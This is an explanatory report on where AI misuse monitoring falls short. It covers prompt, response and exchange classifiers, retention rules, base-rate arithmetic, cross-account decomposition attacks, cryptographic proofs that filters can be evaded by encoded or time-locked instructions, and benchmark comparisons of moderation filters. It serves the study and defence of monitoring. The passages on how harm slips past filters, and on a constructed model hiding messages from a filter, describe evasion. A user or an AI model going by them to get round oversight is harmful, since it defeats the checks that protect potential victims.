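# Blind spots of AI misuse monitoring that relies on outputs, reports and flagged text

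## What misuse monitors inspect and how a case reaches a reviewer

Misuse monitoring is how companies that run AI models try to find people who use them for harm, such as defrauding someone, breaking into computers or planning an attack. A large provider handles far more conversations than its staff could read, so it relies on software that scans text and marks suspicious cases, on complaints from outside, and on a small number of people who examine the marked cases. Part of this monitoring checks what the model writes, on the assumption that if the model helped someone do harm, the help should appear in its answers.

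Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a polite letter telling a company's accounts department that one of its suppliers has changed banks. The user has no connection with the supplier, and the new bank account is the user's own. The model writes the letter, and the provider's software, which checks every response, finds only polite business correspondence. The provider does not know that its model helped with a fraud. Which harmful uses go undetected in this way, and how many would the provider detect if it also examined the prompts, the account's pattern of use or the model's internal activity?

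A *prompt* is everything that goes into the model. It consists of the user's text and files and the standing instructions of the operator, the business that built the application. A *response* is everything that comes back, including code, images and any actions the model takes through software tools. An *exchange* is a prompt and its response, judged together. A *classifier* is a program that sorts text or images into categories, and a *flag* is the mark it puts on an exchange or an account to have it blocked or reviewed. *Output-based monitoring* acts only on responses, on reports about them, or on text that has already been flagged.

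OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both use more than responses to monitor for misuse. But some steps in their procedures rely on outputs, and most cases must pass through those steps before a person reviews them.

### One request, from prompt to ban

The request for the letter arrives as a prompt, which the provider can check before the model answers. For image generation in ChatGPT, OpenAI checks all the text and images going in, and also checks the finished picture. Anthropic compares the digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Checks on uploaded images led to most of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic sent to the US clearing house for such material between January and June 2026. Fingerprint matching accounted for 12,614 of them, and a classifier for images not yet in the databases accounted for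 another 2,018. A monitor limited to the model's responses would not have had access to these images.

Next, the model computes its answer, producing numbers called activations along the way. These provide *internal signals*, which a small classifier called a probe can read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers of this sort for higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text on its way to the user while a separate check examines it. If the check confirms harm, the system stops the response; otherwise the text resumes. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

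Activations are also the shortest-lived evidence. OpenAI tells developers that its abuse-monitoring logs may hold prompts, responses and classifier results, but does not mention activations. The closest thing to a stored record of the computation is a cache of intermediate values, which speeds up repeated prompts and expires within 24 hours. To examine last month's activations, a provider would generally have to run the saved text through the model again, if it still had the text.

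Automated systems then check the conversation. For biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier determines only whether a message concerns one of those subjects. If it does, a slower model, trained to reason about safety policy, determines which category of threat the response belongs to, if any, and blocks high-risk responses. The letter about the bank account would stop at the first tier because it concerns none of those subjects. Other classifiers cover other harms. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes running several at once, each checking for one type of violation. A fraud classifier might well check the letter, but little in it would count as a violation.

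How long a provider keeps a record of a chat depends on whether it was flagged. OpenAI by default keeps the abuse-monitoring logs for its developer service for up to 30 days. When a business customer deletes an ordinary chat, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days, but it may keep a flagged chat for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. The two- and seven-year periods also apply to Anthropic's consumer products. A provider that learns of a new kind of abuse can therefore search much further back through flagged chats than through those its classifiers missed.

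Some customers leave almost no record because they have *zero data retention*, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and responses after processing a request. Eligible businesses can get this arrangement, but consumer ChatGPT plans never had it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Automatic checks still run during each exchange, and OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material, which US law requires it to report. However, the provider can't compare a customer's current request with earlier ones. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks under the arrangement judge each interaction individually, while some serious risks become visible only across several.

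Anthropic responded to the same problem more strictly. Since June 2026, it has by default required exchanges with its most capable models, listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, to be retained for at least 30 days. Many regulated businesses objected. Both companies have since designed arrangements in which automated systems look for patterns across stored exchanges while the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys. Anthropic lets some eligible customers keep zero retention until its version is ready.

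Human review usually begins with a flag. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations stored under the June policy, according to the company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest account of what reviewers then do, at least for threats of violence. Trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer investigation, or ban the account and the person's other accounts. Banned users can appeal. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

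Bans can also follow from accumulated scores. OpenAI warns developers that it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and that an organisation which repeatedly scores high will receive an error and a warning, then lose access if the requests continue, usually past seven days. One customer account may serve an application with thousands of users, and OpenAI can identify the offender only if the customer attaches a stable code to each user. OpenAI recommends these codes but does not require them.

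### What each source of evidence can show

The path just described yields five sources of evidence. The first three, prompts, responses and internal signals, belong to a single exchange. The fourth combines *usage patterns* with *account signals*. Usage patterns appear only over many requests, in their volume, timing and repetition and in the similarity between accounts. Account signals are information about who is using the service and how, such as payment, location and links to other accounts. The fifth source, reports, comes from outside the exchange.

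| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The request in the user's own words, uploaded files, any stated purpose | A purpose the user leaves out or lies about; whether the model helped |
| Responses | The help the model actually gave, including code and actions | Who wanted it, what for, and what happened next |
| Reports | Harm in the outside world, including kinds no classifier looks for | Harm that nobody notices or nobody connects with the model |
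| Usage patterns and account signals | Automation, sudden changes of habit, groups of linked accounts, stolen logins | What the work was about; whether odd behaviour is harmful |
| Internal signals | Signs of harmful content in the computation, sometimes before any text appears | Facts the model never received, such as the user's identity or later deeds |

Stolen logins show why the fourth row is needed. A thief using a bank's account may ask for exactly what the bank's own engineers ask for. The exchange is then identical, and only a change in the account's behaviour reveals the theft. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists stolen customer credentials among the misuse the company saw in 2026 and describes them as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. It gives no count of such cases.

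Output-based monitoring uses this evidence in three forms, which fail for different reasons. The simplest is scanning responses, which works well when the text itself is the harm or a large part of it, as with working attack code, and badly when someone uses harmless text to do harm.

Reports can reveal kinds of harm that nobody anticipated, but they depend on someone noticing the misuse. Anthropic counts user reports as one of the two pillars of its moderation under European law. Its investigators also take leads from other organisations and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. Users of a social network may see a threatening post and complain, but the only witness to a private chatbot conversation is often the offender. An accounts department tricked by a fraudulent letter into paying the wrong bank will call the police or the real supplier, and it has no way of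 knowing that a model wrote the letter.

The remaining form of monitoring reviews only flagged text. OpenAI writes of its child-safety work that human expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". This limitation is easy to underrate because, once a flag exists, reviewers can examine the prompt, the earlier conversation and the account's history. Without a flag, nobody puts those pieces together, even if together they would have revealed the harm. Automated monitoring seems to have a similar limitation. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it has widened the context its monitors take in for high-risk users, so an account apparently has to look suspicious before the monitors examine that wider context.

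### Recall, false positives and the base rate

Privacy and arithmetic are two reasons why providers do not send more conversations to reviewers. A monitor's *recall* is the share of harmful cases that it catches. Its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful, and *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

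Take a service with 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a monitor with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor catches 600 harmful conversations and misses 400. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,999,000 harmless ones, which is just under 100,000. Reviewers therefore receive about 100,600 flags, of which 600 are right. Precision is 0.6%. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

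At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, false positives far outnumber true positives. Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 1%, while cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to 5.7%.

Checking in stages reduces the number of cases people must review, but it cannot raise recall if each later stage checks only what the earlier one flagged. Suppose a slower, more careful model rereads all 100,600 flags, keeps 90% of the correct ones and discards 99% of the false ones. About 1,540 flags remain, which a team of people could review, and 540 of them are correct, a precision of 35%. But the second model has also discarded 60 harmful cases and could not recover the 400 that were never flagged, so overall recall has fallen to 54%.

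Providers can instead lower the threshold for a flag, but this blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, and it set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models. OpenAI likewise warned before releasing GPT-6 Astra that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

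Of these quantities, recall is the hardest to measure. Reviewers can calculate precision by counting how many flags are correct. But the 400 missed cases are among 99.9 million unflagged conversations, roughly one in 250,000, and estimating their number requires surveys or sampling beyond the review of flags. Providers do test their monitors on examples with known answers. OpenAI built its test set for the Astra monitor from borderline cases in real traffic, conversations its investigators had already found, and synthetic examples. Such a test measures recall for the kinds of misuse that someone at the company knew about or thought of, but provides little information about recall for other kinds.

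Enforcement figures also don't show how often monitoring flags innocent users or misses misuse. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous half-year, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The share of appeals that succeeded thus rose from about 3% to about 11%. That share doesn't measure how many bans were mistaken, because the great majority of banned users never appealed, and an innocent user may have switched to a competitor instead. The totals also include bans for breaking the terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported country, which need not involve any harm. They leave out accounts that nobody suspected.

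### Four ways of escaping notice

Some of the 400 misses in the example would be classifier errors, where the harm was evident in the text but the classifier scored it too low. Better classifiers can reduce these errors. Misuse could still escape detection in four other ways, even if classifiers never misjudged the text they were given.

The harm may not be in the text, as with the bank letter and much *dual-use* work, which can serve harmless or harmful ends (looking for weaknesses in software, for example). The user's intention separates the two uses, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes it as often difficult to discern and liable to shift over time. Even a user planning violence may never mention the target, means or timing, so OpenAI keeps its criteria for contacting the police flexible.

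The harm may also emerge only across many texts. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into a harmful whole. A monitor that inspects each exchange separately can correctly pass every one. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for ending zero retention on its strongest models, arguing that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not sufficient. The claim runs against both companies' commercial interest in how customers receive such policies, since retention was what many of their business customers least wanted.

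A third possibility is that the text gets little or no inspection. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* points out that no one can reliably oversee the use of models that people download and run on their own machines. Within a provider's own service, the gap is narrower. A message that the fast classifier classifies as off-topic does not reach the slower model, and an exchange without a flag seldom reaches a person. Under zero data retention, software checks the exchange once and the text is not kept. OpenAI classes account details, billing records and usage statistics as "system data", separate from customer content, so a provider can presumably still notice an unusual surge in volume from a customer whose prompts it does not keep.

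Finally, a flag may lead to no effective action. This differs from *silent misuse*, harmful use that causes no flag and no report while it is going on, but the victim is no better off. A reviewer may dismiss the case for lack of context, or a warning may leave the user days in which to carry on. Blocking one user of an application works only as long as the application's owner keeps that person from coming back. The new privacy arrangements make action depend further on the customer. Under Anthropic's, flags go directly to the customer's own staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. Under OpenAI's, the company learns the type and severity of the suspected activity but cannot read the exchange unless the customer chooses to share it. These arrangements should work well against a thief or a rogue employee, whom the customer has every reason to stop, but they are less reassuring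 when the customer is doing the harm.

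## Theoretical arguments that a transcript may not show harm

The letter about the supplier's new bank account would pass any scanner, because an honest clerk at the supplier could send the same request and receive the same letter. Several researchers have used observations like this to make formal claims about what a monitor can learn from a *transcript*, the written record of one or more exchanges. The claims rest on different assumptions, and extra evidence that answers one claim may be useless against another.

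### The same words from different people

AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* argues informally that a transcript may not show harm. Phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment, "are just regular emails". The malicious content is in the web page or attachment, which the model never sees. Someone running a disinformation campaign can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. A model could refuse these people only by refusing everyone who wants an email or a summary.

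A classifier that reads only the transcript must give identical transcripts the same score. Among people who send identical text, it therefore flags the same share of harmful users as of harmless ones, wherever the provider sets the threshold. A probe has the same limit, because the same text run through the same model produces the same activations. The argument assumes that harmful users write the same text as harmless ones and that the classifier has no other information.

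Suppose that 1,000 people send the same request and one of them means harm. The probability that a given sender means harm is 0.1% before the classifier reads the text and still 0.1% afterwards. Blocking the request stops one harmful user and 999 legitimate ones. Now suppose the provider also has an account signal, such as a link to an account it has already banned, which is 100 times as likely among harmful users as among legitimate ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

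posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1 ÷ 999) × 100 ≈ 0.1

The probability is now 100 ÷ 1,099, or about 9%. If a larger population of a million senders included 1,000 harmful ones, and the signal appeared on half of the harmful accounts and 0.5% of the legitimate ones, it would mark 500 harmful users and 4,995 legitimate ones. It would miss the other 500 harmful users.

Whether 9% is enough depends on what the provider plans to do. It easily justifies a closer look by a reviewer, but hardly a ban. Blocking every marked account makes sense if preventing one harmful use is worth turning away about ten legitimate users. Without the signal, the provider would have to turn away 999 legitimate users for each harmful use it prevented, which it might accept for help with a dangerous virus but not for business letters. A second signal of the same strength would raise the probability to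 about 91%, but only if the two signals were independent both among harmful users and among legitimate ones. A foreign payment card and an unfamiliar location are not independent in this sense, because an innocent traveller has both.

The best reply to the argument is to collect evidence that doesn't depend on what the user types. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that any context a system infers from the chat comes from the user, who can invent it. Wybitul proposes that providers verify users before giving them certain kinds of answer, with an identity check costing under $2 for moderately sensitive material and a professional biosafety certificate for the most sensitive biology. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of queries, though it could affect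 most of a virologist's. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly proposes vetting both the user and the intended use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that identity checks make bans harder to escape, because a banned user would have to pass the check again.

Like the account signal, verification is evidence that a request is legitimate, but not proof. A certificate shows that someone has had training, but a trained person can still mean harm or have their password stolen. Wybitul's framework was also an untested proposal. Wybitul acknowledges that it ties real names to sensitive questions and could shut out researchers in countries that issue no suitable certificate.

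Another reply is to judge the whole account instead of a single query. AI Snake Oil notes that an investigator reviewing an account afterward may have hundreds of queries as evidence, and sometimes a completed attack to compare them with.

The argument also has exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whoever asks for it, so a classifier can judge the harm from the image alone. The essay originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. Many developers refuse all nude images anyway because they can accept losing the legitimate requests, though they could not accept refusing all emails.

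### Acceptable answers that add up

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) formally treats harm that emerges only across several exchanges. It describes a filter as a rule with a set of permissible texts. If the model's answer is in the set, the filter returns it; otherwise, the filter substitutes a text that is. Even a filter that never made a mistake would guarantee nothing about what a person could build from several permissible answers, because the person combines them elsewhere. For example, a harmful program can consist of functions that ordinary programs also need.

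*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses logical notation to express the same idea, that some subset of the messages together realises a harmful intent. Its formal model adds that even a monitor with access to the whole record may have to detect a goal its designers never described, because nobody can list all harmful intents in advance.

One objection is that a person who knows how to fit the pieces together may not have needed much help. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, deal with this by measuring what the person gains. They distinguish a *security adversary*, who succeeds by making the model produce a forbidden text, from an *inferential adversary*, who succeeds by getting better at answering a forbidden question. Where the question has one correct answer, their measure compares the adversary's confidence in that answer before and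 after using the model:

leakage = confidence after × log(confidence after ÷ confidence before)

A rise from 10% to 90% scores a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%. Both are ninefold increases, but only the first gives the adversary a usable answer.

Their central theorem assumes that a provider limits the expected leakage of each answer to a small amount ε, even for the adversary who could gain most from that answer. Over *k* answers, the total leakage is at most *k* × ε plus a term for dependence between the answers. That term is zero if the answers are independent given what the adversary already believed. The theorem confirms that small leaks can accumulate, but it also supports a reply to the composition argument, because a provider that controls both the leakage per answer and the number of answers can cap the total.

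Limiting leakage makes the model less useful to legitimate users. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a mechanism that returns the model's real answer with a certain probability and an empty reply otherwise. If the provider allows at most 1 unit of leakage over 50 answers and the dependence term is zero, each answer may leak 0.02 units. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.2 units, the mechanism can return real answers only 10% of the time, and a legitimate user with the same question gets a tenth of the usefulness. A further theorem covers every mechanism that enforces such a limit. The loss is greatest for people whose questions are close to the forbidden one, such as virologists.

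To enforce any limit over *k* answers, the provider must also know which answers went to the same person. A *stateful monitor* stores earlier requests and evaluates new ones together with them. If it can group all the requests that belong to one harmful task, it can block the request that would complete the task. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the provider cannot link the accounts involved, the same visible requests could come from one hidden project or from several unrelated users. Nothing computed from those requests, including responses, classifier scores and activations, can distinguish the two cases. The provider needs information from outside the transcript, such as verified identities. Without it, catching people who act together means flagging ordinary users who behave like them, as *The Limits of Query Monitoring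 against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) also finds.

These results show only what can happen. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) reports experiments in which harm emerged across sessions, but says they do not establish how common this is in deployed services. Measuring that would require private logs that the researchers could not access.

### Filters that cannot do enough computation

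In the arguments above, the monitor lacks a fact it needs to identify the harm. A third group of results concerns transcripts that contain the harm, but in a form the filter cannot recognise.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is of a permitted kind. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which handle texts of limited length on computers with limited memory, although judging what a program will do remains hard in practice. Their second theorem does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code a user specifies, that the user may know a code the provider does not, and that the filter must treat a coded harmful text as harmful. Any acceptable text might then be a harmful one in code,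 so a consistent filter must permit everything or nothing. This conclusion depends heavily on ignoring how likely it is that a given text is harmful. A filter that weighs probabilities can permit a cake recipe because it is almost certainly not a harmful text in code.

The strongest claims come from cryptography. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that certain filters must fail if certain puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe (*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, 2025; conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, 2026). The proofs mainly assume the existence of *time-lock puzzles*, which anyone can set quickly but which take many steps to solve, even with extra computers working in parallel. Roughly, a model with enough time can recover an instruction that a faster filter cannot tell from ordinary text.

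The two versions contain four main results about filters that accept or reject. A computation is "polynomial-time" if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which is the usual theoretical standard for feasibility.

| What the filter reads | Filters that fail | Main assumption | Special condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles | The model has an unusual mode that certain prompts trigger |
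| Prompts | All polynomial-time filters | One-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse | The model and the harmful user share a secret key |
| Prompts | All polynomial-time filters | Public-key encryption | The model has a public key, which the harmful user relies on and the filter also knows |
| Prompts and responses | All polynomial-time filters, even ones slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles | Neither the model nor the filter can measure the harm directly |

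The theorems prove that filtering fails for some possible model, but not that it fails for Claude or ChatGPT, and the 2025 version acknowledges that the model it constructs "may exhibit contrived behavior". Ball and colleagues answer that an outside body without access to a model's weights needs a filter that works for any model, so a single counterexample is enough. That seems right for an outside auditor, but a provider monitoring for misuse is better placed because its filter has to work only on its own models, and it has access to their weights and activations. The 2026 version similarly concludes that filtering requires access to the model's internals and about as much computing power as the model itself. Internal signals may therefore help providers detect misuse.

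The result in the first row of the table also depends on how much faster the filter is than the model. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the condition is that the filter runs in time *t*^ε and the model in time *t*, with ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a model that takes a trillion steps would have a filter that takes a million. Ball and colleagues give the real-life example of a guard model with about 12 billion parameters protecting a much larger model. That gap is probably far smaller than a millionfold, and the theorem does not establish whether it is wide enough.

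The output result, in the last row, is broader because it covers filters slower than the model, but it is also easier to misread. Ball and colleagues imagine harm that can be measured only by its eventual effects in the world. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They say outright that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

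Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) reply to the output theorem in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. On their reading, the constructed model hides a secret message in its answer, and the measure of harm works by reading that message. The proof therefore needs a model and a measure designed to share a hidden channel, and a task that is hard for the filter but not for the measure. They also prove that if one system proposes answers and another judges them, and each is secure for its own part, then the combination is secure. They assume a secure judge and do not show how to build one. They accept that such a judge may have to be about as complex as the system it checks, so the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

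### What follows for recall

One undetectable case is enough to make a theorem of this kind true. Recall is an average over the cases that occur, so a monitor could catch 999 of every 1,000 harmful cases without contradicting the results above. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, measured something closer to an average, the rate of harmful outputs when a range of models received adversarial prompts. The rate fell as the filters received more computing power, then levelled off above zero. This plateau is compatible with the theorems, but ordinary classifier errors could also produce one.

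The identical-text argument does put a number on average recall, or would if anyone knew one of its inputs. Let *s* be the share of harmful cases whose transcripts look exactly like those of harmless users, and let *g* be the share of those lookalike harmless requests that the provider is willing to block. Even a classifier that is perfect on everything else then satisfies:

recall ≤ (1 − *s*) + *s* × *g*

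If *s* is 30% and *g* is 1%, recall cannot exceed 70.3%. The provider chooses *g*, and one that refuses all intimate images has set it to 100%. This removes the ceiling but also refuses legitimate users' requests. Theory does not determine *s*, which must vary widely between harms. It should be close to zero for child abuse images and high for fraudulent business letters.

The share of harmful cases whose text is identical to that of harmless ones also limits what a provider gains by adding more filters. *Superintelligence Strategy* defends imperfect safeguards by comparing them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. If three checks each miss 30% of harmful cases, and their misses are independent, only 2.7% of cases get past all three. But if the 30% are cases with identical text, and all three checks read only the transcript, they miss the same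 cases and nearly all of the 30% get through. An identity check or a complaint from a victim might catch some of these cases, but another classifier reading the same transcript would not.

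## Controlled tests of classifiers on prompts, responses and both

A prompt classifier and a response classifier process different text, so each may catch cases that the other misses. Researchers can measure what each contributes by running the same labeled conversations through each classifier alone and through both together. The labels let them calculate recall directly, at least for harm that a label can capture.

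### The same filter in different positions

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared filtering the prompt, the response and both. The team, from Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire, used 1,250 short English conversations. Annotators wrote the prompts, which dealt with sex, hate, violence and self-harm and ranged from harmless to severe. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 responded once to each prompt, with external filtering switched off. Annotators labelled the prompts and responses separately. The filter was Microsoft's commercial moderation service, which blocked whatever it flagged.

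The team repeated the comparison on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of messages people had sent to a chatbot. GPT-5 wrote new responses, a different filter blocked content, and language models graded the results. In both tests, *usefulness* is the share of all conversations in which the user sees a harmless and relevant response, and *harmful exposure* is the share in which the user sees a harmful one.

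| Position of the filter | Usefulness, 1,250 conversations | Harmful exposure, 1,250 conversations | Usefulness, ToxicChat | Harmful exposure, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.00% | 3.68% | 95.79% | 1.33% |
| Prompt only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 84.31% | 0.28% |
| Response only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 92.55% | 0.62% |
| Both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 83.20% | 0.19% |

Filtering only the response kept far more of the useful answers than filtering the prompt, because the models already handled most harmful prompts safely. Annotators judged 618 of the 1,250 prompts harmful, but only 37 of those led to a harmful response. In the other cases the model refused or answered safely, and a refusal that engages with the request counts as useful. The prompt filter blocked 622 conversations before the model could respond, while the response filter blocked 120.

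However, the gap in usefulness exaggerates the harm to innocent users. Only 41 of the prompt filter's 622 blocks fell on prompts that annotators considered harmless, compared with 26 of the response filter's 120. More than nine-tenths of the useful responses that the prompt filter lost were to harmful prompts. In these cases, the user received a standard notice instead of an explained refusal or a safe alternative. That matters to a company selling a chatbot but has little to do with missed misuse.

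For recall, the order is reversed. Without a filter, users would have seen 46 harmful responses. The response filter stopped 16 of them (35%), the prompt filter 30 (65%), and the two together 34 (74%). On ToxicChat, recall was 53%, 79% and 85%, respectively. Using both filters let fewer harmful responses through because a response reached the user only if both missed it, and their misses overlapped little more than they would by chance. If the misses had been independent, about 10 of the 46 would have passed both filters, and 12 did.

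The response filter did worst when the harm was in the response, probably in part because Hu and colleagues used the same filter in every position, and both filters they tested suit short, prompt-like text. In the first test, the median prompt had 17 words and the median response had 152. A filter trained on long responses might have caught more. But a filter that checks only prompts can also miss harm, since nine of the 46 harmful responses followed harmless prompts. In one case, the prompt only stated that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument, and the model's response added a description of how it crushed fingers.

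Checking prompts also helps a provider find dangerous users, because a harmful request is evidence about the user even when the model refuses it and the response usually contains nothing to flag. In the first test, the prompt filter flagged 94% of the harmful prompts, while the response filter flagged the responses to only 15% of them. A provider could avoid much of the trade-off by recording flagged prompts without blocking them and blocking only harmful responses. The experiment did not test this arrangement, because every flag led to a block or a rewrite.

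When a second model rewrote the 120 blocked responses, 117 of the new versions passed the filter, and annotators found all of them safe and relevant. This brought usefulness back up to 95.04%. Recall did not improve, because the system rewrote only what the filter had flagged, so users still saw the same 30 harmful responses.

The differences shrink on real traffic. Microsoft replayed 150,454 prompts from two days of use, first with both filters and then with the response filter alone. The response filter alone blocked about 38 fewer harmless requests and let through about two more harmful responses. About 118 harmful responses got through even with both filters. These counts depend on an automatic grader that nobody could verify, because privacy rules barred staff from reading the conversations.

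A check on the finished response can also come too late. In a chat, the provider can hold the text until the filter approves it, or stream it and retract it after the user may have read it. But a model with tools can act before it finishes responding. If the user with the fraudulent bank letter had also asked such a model to email it, the email could have gone out before a filter checked the final message, which might say only that the letter had been sent. Hu and colleagues conclude that such systems need checks on the prompt or on each action, though they tested only chats. Some developers treat this as a separate problem. *UniGuard* (2026) compares several guards, including general ones for prompts and responses and one, AgentDoG, for risks that arise over a series of tool calls and their results.

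### What a response check adds to a prompt check

In Hu's first test, adding the response filter to the prompt filter stopped only four more harmful responses. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, found a similarly small gain with a different design. Jev is a model that takes a question, such as whether a text is harmful, and returns a probability. They used it to guard Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that answered 527 of 720 prompts labelled harmful without a guardrail.

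Their system blocked a prompt if Jev put the probability of harm at 90% or more and let it through without further checks if the probability was below 30%. For prompts in between, the model wrote a response and Jev reviewed it. The system answered 47 of the 720 harmful prompts without the review step and 40 with it. The review also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 4 to 10 out of 250. One of the authors read the 13 responses that the review had blocked and judged seven harmful and six safe.

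Jev scored each response without the prompt, so it had no access to any purpose the user had stated. This may explain some of the errors. For example, one harmless prompt asked how to stage a massacre for a television show. Jev gave the prompt a 41% probability of harm and the response 64%, which was enough to block the response.

The extra step also showed no clear advantage over a simpler design. A single check on the prompt, with its threshold set to produce the same 10 refusals of harmless prompts, let through about 33 harmful prompts instead of 40. Tuning all the thresholds of the more complex system reduced its count to about 28. But when Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned both designs on part of the data and tested them on the rest, the two performed equally well, and the tuned version of the complex system no longer used the response review. The counts are approximate because a prompt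 counts as "answered" whenever the system does not refuse it, even if the answer is safe. In a sample of 40 harmful prompts that the unguarded model had answered, six of the answers were safe.

### Reading the response together with its prompt

Anthropic's *exchange classifier* evaluates a response together with its prompt. The company's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another that saw only responses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier. It scores the prompt first, then scores each new batch of text as the model writes, along with the prompt and the response so far. It can stop the response partway. The system reuses its computation on earlier text instead of processing the whole conversation again for each batch.

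An exchange classifier has an advantage with a response such as "the second one, but for twice as long", which could be cooking advice or something dangerous depending on the question. It can tell which if the prompt makes it clear, but it still cannot identify the bank letter as fraud.

Some evidence suggests that classifiers have better recall when they read the prompt and response together. Anthropic paid testers to seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers, and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which reads both the prompt and the response. At the older rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four failures, so the difference could be chance. Including two later systems that also used exchange classifiers, the total is eight failures in 993,000 attempts,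 compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. That difference is probably real, but access to the prompt may not explain all of it. The exchange classifier was a larger model than the response classifier it replaced, and the later systems used newer models still.

The first exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair. Cunningham and colleagues then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which passed on about 10% of traffic and cut the cost to 27.8% of the older pair's. In the final version, a probe on the model's activations does the initial screening and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which brings the cost down to 3.5% of the older pair's. The team ran this version on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring requests without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of requests.

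The size of that improvement depends on the baseline. The paper's introduction compares 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its earlier system in 2025. A later comparison of all four systems gives refusal rates of 0.073% for the older pair and 0.038% for the first exchange classifier. By those figures, the final version refuses about a third fewer requests than the older pair but more than the first exchange classifier. None of these rates shows how many of the refused requests were legitimate.

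### Specialised products and general models

Anthropic's classifiers cover a few kinds of weapon. Detecting every kind of misuse requires much wider coverage, which several products on the market in early 2025 did not offer. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested these products with BELLS, their benchmark for systems that supervise language models. It includes 330 plainly harmful prompts, 30 in each of 11 categories. For comparison, they asked general models with no special training and almost no instructions whether each prompt was harmful or benign.

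These selected results show the share of harmful prompts that each system detected. The first four rows are products or models made for supervision. The fourth, NVIDIA's NeMo, puts a detailed set of instructions around GPT-3.5.

| System | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Malware and hacking | Fraud and deception | Disinformation | Expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
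| Lakera Guard | 63% | 90% | 83% | 47% | 43% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70% | 80% | 87% | 47% | 47% |
| NeMo | 100% | 93% | 90% | 87% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 97% | 97% | 70% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 97% | 70% | 20% |

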